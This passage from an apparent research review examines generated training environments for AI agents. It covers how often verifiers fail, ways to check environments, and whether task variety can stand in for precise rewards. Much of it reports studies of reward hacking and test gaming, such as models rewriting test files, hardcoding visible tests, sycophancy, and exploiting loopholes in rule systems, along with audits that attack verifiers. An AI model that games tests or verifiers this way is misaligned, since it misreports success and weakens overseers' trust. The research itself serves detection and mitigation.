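The engineer chose none of the percentages in the last row, and they will change as the agent improves. Another model might generate more night scenes or write code for them with fewer errors. To reproduce the training, other researchers would need either the prompt, the exact model, the filter and the agent's history, or a copy of every program and a record of how often the agent trained on each one.

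Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, found well-established methods for checking whether environments are correct, but they describe the evaluation of diversity, complexity and realism as under-researched. A set of tasks can therefore pass the usual checks even if, for example, it contains almost no night scenes.

Using one model to write and check the tasks also makes errors harder to find. If 10% of tasks contain a mistake, an independent checker that catches 90% of mistakes would leave 1% of tasks faulty. If half of the mistakes come from misunderstandings the checker shares with the writer, it would miss all of those and 10% of the rest, leaving 5.5% of tasks faulty.

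### How often verifiers fail

Several audits have counted faulty tasks and verifiers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) covers 1,860 computer tasks from five collections. The researchers told three language models to pass each verifier without solving the task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports similar attacks on software tasks, with one attempt each. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) covers 720 tasks on generated websites.

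| Tasks | Fault | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five collections of computer tasks | An attacker can pass without solving the task | 409 of 1,860 (22%) |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Same | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE | Same | 9 of 112 (8%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Same | 2 of 62 (3%) |
| Generated websites, before repairs | An impossible task counts as possible | 12.4% |
| Generated websites, after repairs | Same | 2.3% |

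People wrote many of the computer and software tasks, so language models are not the only source of weak verifiers. The attack results may be too low because a better attacker could find more flaws. The website figures may also be too low because they count a task only if both a separate program and the researchers judged it impossible.

Even if an attacker can fool a verifier, an agent that is trying to do the task may not. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* used a language model to check results on public leaderboards, and it found only 12 wrong passes among the 1,344 it checked for DeepSWE. The risk is higher in reinforcement learning, because an agent makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever passes.

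*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies on faulty verifiers, concludes that agents can exploit a consistent error if they can reach the situation that triggers it. In one of these studies, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs after the agent found answers, most of them empty, that the verifier wrongly accepted. In another, six models first learned from examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating, and two of the models started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

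*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, reports that this happened with its own verifier, which used a language model to judge parts of an answer. During training, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which led the judge to accept them by mistake. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this.

### Ways to check generated environments

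If a trusted version of an environment already exists, engineers can compare the new code with it. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) used language models to write faster versions of games and physics simulators. They tested single components, then combinations, then whole episodes with the same actions in both versions. Finally, they trained agents in each version and tested them in the other.

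With all the tests, including the component tests, the language model needed five attempts to produce a correct version of a simulated running robot. When it could compare only whole episodes, it still hadn't produced one after 42 attempts. One error was a force with the wrong sign, which was hard to identify from its effects on the whole robot.

In a Pokémon battle game, agents trained in the fast version won 40.6% of games in both versions. The evidence for the running robot is weaker. Karten and colleagues count its two versions as equivalent, but the average returns of agents trained in the new version differed by 107 between the two, more than the team's limit of 100.

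This method is of little use for a completely new environment. Karten and colleagues also implemented a card game from rules they found on the web. They first produced a Python version and then checked a faster version against it. The test shows that the two programs agree, but both could implement the rules incorrectly in the same way.

Engineers can still test a new verifier with answers they already know to be right or wrong. *Gaia2* altered correct solutions, some in ways that should not matter and others in ways that should make them fail, and checked whether the verifier accepted the first kind and rejected the second. Known solutions also help to check an audit. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, an attacking model appeared to have fooled the verifiers of 14 software tasks, but three of those verifiers accepted only the correct repair.

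Independent checks during training can help even if they cover only some answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) taught a small language model both correct answers and wrong answers that its verifier would accept. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's reward rose while its share of correct answers fell. When the training was corrected using an audit of a random quarter of the accepted answers, the share of correct answers rose. The model and task were very simple, so larger agents may need more checking.

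People can also read a random sample of the tasks. If they find no faults in 300, probably fewer than 1% of all the tasks are faulty, but in a collection of 10,000 that could still mean almost 100 faulty tasks.

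## Whether broader training distributions can replace a precise reward

Checking every reward in a collection of 10,000 generated tasks takes much more work than generating another 10,000. Designers may therefore rely on variety, hoping that an agent with enough different experience will learn what they meant even if some rewards are imprecise.

An agent generalizes its capabilities if it still acts competently in new situations, and it generalizes the intended goal if it still uses that competence for what the designer wants. The CoinRun agent that dodged every obstacle and ran past the coin had generalized its capabilities but not the intended goal. Most experiments on broad training measure only capability generalization.

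### The case for variety

Varying the training environments breaks accidental correlations. If the coin can be anywhere, an agent that always runs right no longer earns the full reward, so the designer has fixed the problem without changing the reward function.

The design work grows with the number of cues, k, that an agent might follow instead of the goal, and not with the 2ᵏ combinations of those cues. Suppose a designer knows of 20 cues, and each can either point to the goal or not. There are over a million combinations (2²⁰), but the designer needs only 20 random settings, one for each cue.

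The agent doesn't need to see every combination either. If each setting is an independent coin flip, the chance that a given pair of cues agrees on all of 20 levels is 1 in 2²⁰. The 20 cues and the goal make 210 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair agrees on all 20 levels is at most 210 in 2²⁰, or about 0.02%. A few dozen random levels are therefore almost certain to contain evidence against each cue, though the agent may need many more to learn from it.

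The argument has limits. An agent that pursues the right goal except under one particular combination of the 20 cues goes wrong on about one level in a million, so training would hardly penalize it. Some features, like the red marks on the hot pans, should not vary independently. The generator also has no setting for a cue that nobody thought of, so that cue stays the same however many levels it produces.

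The designer can also vary the goal and give it to the agent as input. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) did this in the first version of XLand. An XLand goal is a logical formula built from simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent". Objects come in three colours and four shapes. If each goal named one of these 12 kinds of object at random, an agent that ignored the goal and always fetched the same kind would succeed about one time in 12, so the reward strongly favours reading the goal. But if every purple object were also the largest in its world, the agent could still learn that "purple" means "largest".

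### What new situations demand of the reward

Every added situation needs a correct reward, so a broader distribution gives the reward more chances to be wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) illustrates this with four gridworlds. Each has a narrow version, in which following the reward leads to the intended behaviour, and a wider version, in which an agent can exploit the reward.

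| Task | What the wider version adds | What the reward then favours |
|---|---|---|
| Collect diamonds, avoid rocks | A switch that changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 | Flipping the switch and collecting rocks |
| Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden square | Episodes with no supervisor, in which crossing costs nothing | Taking the shortcut when nobody is watching |
| Move a box upwards | A square that pays +5 | Triggering the square repeatedly, which moves the box down |
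| Water tomatoes | A bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato | Going to the bucket |

The agents trained first in the narrow versions and then in the wider ones. An ordinary learning algorithm learned the exploit in all four tasks when the reward was flawed, but it learned the intended behaviour in the same wide levels when the reward was corrected. Training in wider levels was therefore not harmful in itself, but it did not make up for the flawed reward.

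Opryshko and colleagues' method uses the narrow levels as evidence of what the designer wants, much as inverse reward design does. When the agent gets an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of it, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both by the agent's current estimate of return and discards the new experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. Agents trained this way did about as well as those trained on the corrected reward. But whoever built the narrow gridworlds had to know which switch or bucket to leave out. Three simulated robot tasks didn't require this knowledge, because random movements rarely triggered the flaw and so supplied enough clean data.

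Training on varied environments can reduce the incentive to exploit some flaws. Suppose an agent trains equally often on 100 environments, each with a different flaw in its verifier. Any one exploit earns reward in only 1% of tasks, and with 10,000 environments, in only 0.01%. But if all the verifiers share a flaw, such as accepting any answer that contains the right digits, the same exploit works in every environment. Training then reinforces it as if it were part of the task, and adding environments gives the agent more practice at it.

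*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), argues that a model can learn from a task it generates only if something can evaluate the outcome, and that evaluations become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence. If the agent, the task generator and the evaluator all adapt to one another, scores within the system can keep rising while performance by outside standards stagnates or falls.

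Broad competence can also make a wrong goal more harmful. An agent that can navigate, use tools and recover from setbacks can pursue that goal in places its designer never tested, which an agent that has only learned to exploit one maze cannot do.

### Older results from games

The early experiments measured breadth by the number of training levels. In CoinRun, an unlimited supply of levels worked best, and agents saw about 2 million different ones during training. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a deeper network did better on new levels for every size of training set, and that adding randomness to the agents' actions helped.

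The same study includes a second game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random over the level, so running right is not enough. Agents still overfitted with training sets of up to about 4,000 levels, much as in CoinRun. Because such tests measure only how well an agent's skills carry over to new levels from the same generator, they could not have revealed that agents in one of the games had learned to ignore the coin.

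Justesen and colleagues (2018), whose work Cobbe and colleagues summarise, trained agents on generated levels of several games and tested them on levels designed by people. The agents' performance depended strongly on which generator had produced the training levels, so training on many levels from one generator was not enough to ensure that they did well on the human-designed levels.

XLand varied the terrain, the objects, the goals and the other players. In the 2021 study, the final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had not trained on. This result depended on task selection as well as breadth. The training system continually selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, and removing this selection in one experiment cut performance by about 65%.

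*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the successor, AdA, which also has to discover hidden rules by trial and error. The researchers compared training on a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games) with training on a pool of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on unseen tasks, especially the ones they did worst on, and the larger of two models benefited more. Each result comes from a single training run, though the researchers had found little variation between runs.

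In one of the 2021 tests, Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. Over 500 simple tasks, the agent did almost exactly as well as one whose memory they had erased at the moment of the change. It was therefore following its current goal input, not just continuing what it had been doing. This is good evidence that varying the goal across training tasks teaches an agent to read it.

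However, the agent followed the goal as written. In the task "Stop rolling", it had to keep a sphere from reaching the bottom of a slope, and it earned reward whenever the sphere was neither on the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. An earlier generation of the agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting reward while it fell. The final generation threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, which often earned reward for the rest of the episode. More training led to the intended behaviour here, but probably because that behaviour earned more reward than the loophole. If dropping the sphere had earned more, further training should have made the agent better at dropping it.

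XLand also shows that agents can fail when a test changes a feature that never varied in training. No training world had a pit that agents could not escape. In a hand-made test with a chasm, the agents fell in and stayed there.

XLand's simulator computes each reward from the goal formula, so its designers could write one general rule that covers every combination of world and game instead of 25 billion separate rewards. This is the most favourable case for broad training, because new tasks don't require new judgments about what counts as success. The approach works only for goals that the formula language can express exactly, and even an exact formula can differ from what its author had in mind, as "Stop rolling" shows.

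### More environments for language models

Recent studies have examined the same question for language models, counting environments instead of levels. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments for tasks such as sorting numbers, solving Sudoku and finding integrals. Each has a problem generator, a difficulty setting and a verifier. Training picks environments uniformly at random and adds harder problems when the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current ones right.

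To isolate the effect of variety, Zeng and colleagues trained four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each set containing all the smaller ones. They tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. Every model did better when trained on more environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the gain must have come from variety rather than the amount of data.

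They also took a small model whose original training had stopped producing gains and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for continuing the original training with over three times as much computation. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of variety, because RLVE's problems also adapted to the model, unlike the original data.

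*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. A model trained on 20,000 generated problems from four environments did better on unfamiliar mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. The two training sets differed in source as well as in number of environments, so variety may not fully explain the result.

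Training in one environment can reduce performance in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training on BabyAI, a gridworld with written instructions, cut a model's score in a simulated online shop from 28.59 to 10.25, but training in the shop improved results elsewhere. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also found that training in one domain often lowered success in others, though some domains lowered it much less. In one comparison, the best domains to train on were simulated science experiments and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and features related to planning helped explain the differences between domains.

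The number of environments can also matter less than other kinds of variety. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) first trained models on worked solutions to RLVE puzzles, then used reinforcement learning on a different set of puzzles. They counted a test puzzle as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. For one model, using solutions written by twelve different models instead of one raised the share of puzzles solved by about 18 percentage points. Drawing the solutions from 399 environments instead of 16 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point when twelve models had written them. The experiment varied the worked solutions and not the environments used for reinforcement learning, so it doesn't contradict Zeng and colleagues.

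In their survey, Li and colleagues leave it to future research to find laws that relate the number of environments to an agent's abilities. Existing results show that variety often helps, but a designer can't use them to calculate how much a hundred more environments would add.

### Breadth built on precise rewards

RLVE used a broad range of environments but still relied on precise rewards. Zeng and colleagues wrote and checked the environments by hand. They had tried using language models, but found it hard to get unambiguous problems and verifiers that could handle the full variety of answers.

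Even a simple puzzle involves choices about the reward. In one RLVE environment, the model has to count the permutations that meet certain conditions. The environment computes the reward by dividing the smaller of the model's answer and the correct answer by the larger, then raising the result to the tenth power. An answer that is 5% too low earns about 0.6. This partial credit helps a model that is close to the right method, but it also rewards a model for estimating well instead of counting. Designers face similar choices for each new kind of problem, and adding more problems of the same kind doesn't resolve them.

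The held-out tests in RLVE measure capability. If the verifiers are reliable, a model that aims for correct answers and one that aims for whatever the verifier accepts write the same answers and get the same scores.

The programming problems in ImpossibleBench are distinguishing levels for these two aims. Their tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by gaming the tests.

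### Whether gaming spreads between environments

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment for studying how gaming spreads. A model has to combine several given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that holds the problem and the file that tests the answer. The training reward checks only whether the test passes, so changing the target or rewriting the test earns the same reward as solving the problem. A separate calculation, whose result the model never receives, shows whether the model solved the original problem.

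Of eight models trained directly with this reward, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then tried training the models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before training them with the reward. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1% that cheated. Several models that had not cheated before now learned to, and two of them cheated on over 96% of the final test problems, though one model of similar size never did.

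The team then gave three models problems from HumanEval, an ordinary programming benchmark, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. A language model judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests relied on cheating, such as copying the expected answers into the code.

| Model | Cheating on HumanEval before training | After both stages of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
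| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

The third model, Qwen3-8B, cheated in 3% of cases after learning from the examples and in 17% after reinforcement learning.

In Countdown-Code, the model that cheated most often rewrote the test file. On HumanEval, models cheated by writing code that worked only for the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward, not just one technique. That weakens the hope that different flaws in different environments will cancel out, because looking for a trick could be rewarded in every task even if no single trick works in more than 1% of them.

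Other studies point the same way:

- *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model specifically to exploit rewards. Practice at gaming programming tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Practice at sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training on three kinds of gaming together had a stronger effect than training on any one.
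- In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models learned to find loopholes in systems of rules. The best model trained only on historical regulations did over 15 percentage points better on invented rules than models trained directly on those invented rules.
- *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether training a model to have a particular character would protect it. After reinforcement learning on exploitable programming tasks, the researchers measured gaming on held-out tasks, including ImpossibleBench. The character training did not prevent it.

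The result on regulations is especially hard to reconcile with the argument that broader training can replace a precise reward. The historical rules contained several interacting loopholes, and whenever the model found one, the researchers closed it, so the model had to look for another. This realistic variety made the model better at finding loopholes in general than narrow practice did. However, the 15-point figure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it compares the best of several saved versions of the model with ordinary training.

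Models can also game a reward without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted safety gridworlds for language models and found that leading models earned high visible rewards while doing worse on a hidden safety objective. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. The models' broad earlier training had not taught them to infer the hidden objective.

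Harder tasks seem to make models more likely to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games with deliberate loopholes, and for most models and games, the rate at which models exploited the loopholes rose steadily with difficulty. Systems like RLVE make problems harder as the model improves, so if a verifier has a loophole, they may keep the model working on problems where cheating is the easiest way to succeed.

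### When honest behaviour spreads instead

The same kind of transfer can help a designer. Khalifa and colleagues repeated their training with a penalty for cheating. An honest solution still earned 1 and a failure 0, while a cheat earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the penalty. Larger penalties reduced cheating in other environments as well. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a second programming benchmark.

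The reward was still imperfect, since cheating earned more than failing even under the largest penalty, but honest success earned the most. The reward also required little extra information, because a program could detect cheating by checking whether the model had altered a file it should have left alone. A designer may therefore gain more from correcting one common flaw than from adding many environments that share it.

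Removing the cheating examples before training worked even better. Cheating stayed close to zero throughout reinforcement learning, although it still earned reward, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. The reward still isn't safe, because two of the original models found the loophole without any examples, and others might find it in a longer or more varied search.

Detectors of gaming may not transfer between domains as readily as gaming itself does. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, practice at gaming code had the strongest effect on other kinds of gaming. But detectors transferred poorly between code gaming and the other two kinds, sycophancy and needlessly long answers, with scores of 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Transfer between those two was much better, at 0.75 to 0.77. A designer who checks for gaming in one domain could therefore miss its effects in another.

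Of these studies, those that vary the number of environments mostly rely on dependable verifiers, and those on gaming mostly cover only a few domains. A more direct test would mix flawed environments with growing numbers of sound ones and measure gaming on tasks like ImpossibleBench. The share of training spent on flawed environments would have to stay constant. Otherwise, going from 20 environments to 1,000, with 10 flawed ones in both cases, would cut that share from 50% to 1%, and gaming might fall only because it was rewarded less often. If gaming fell even with a constant share, variety would be making up for some of the reward's imprecision.
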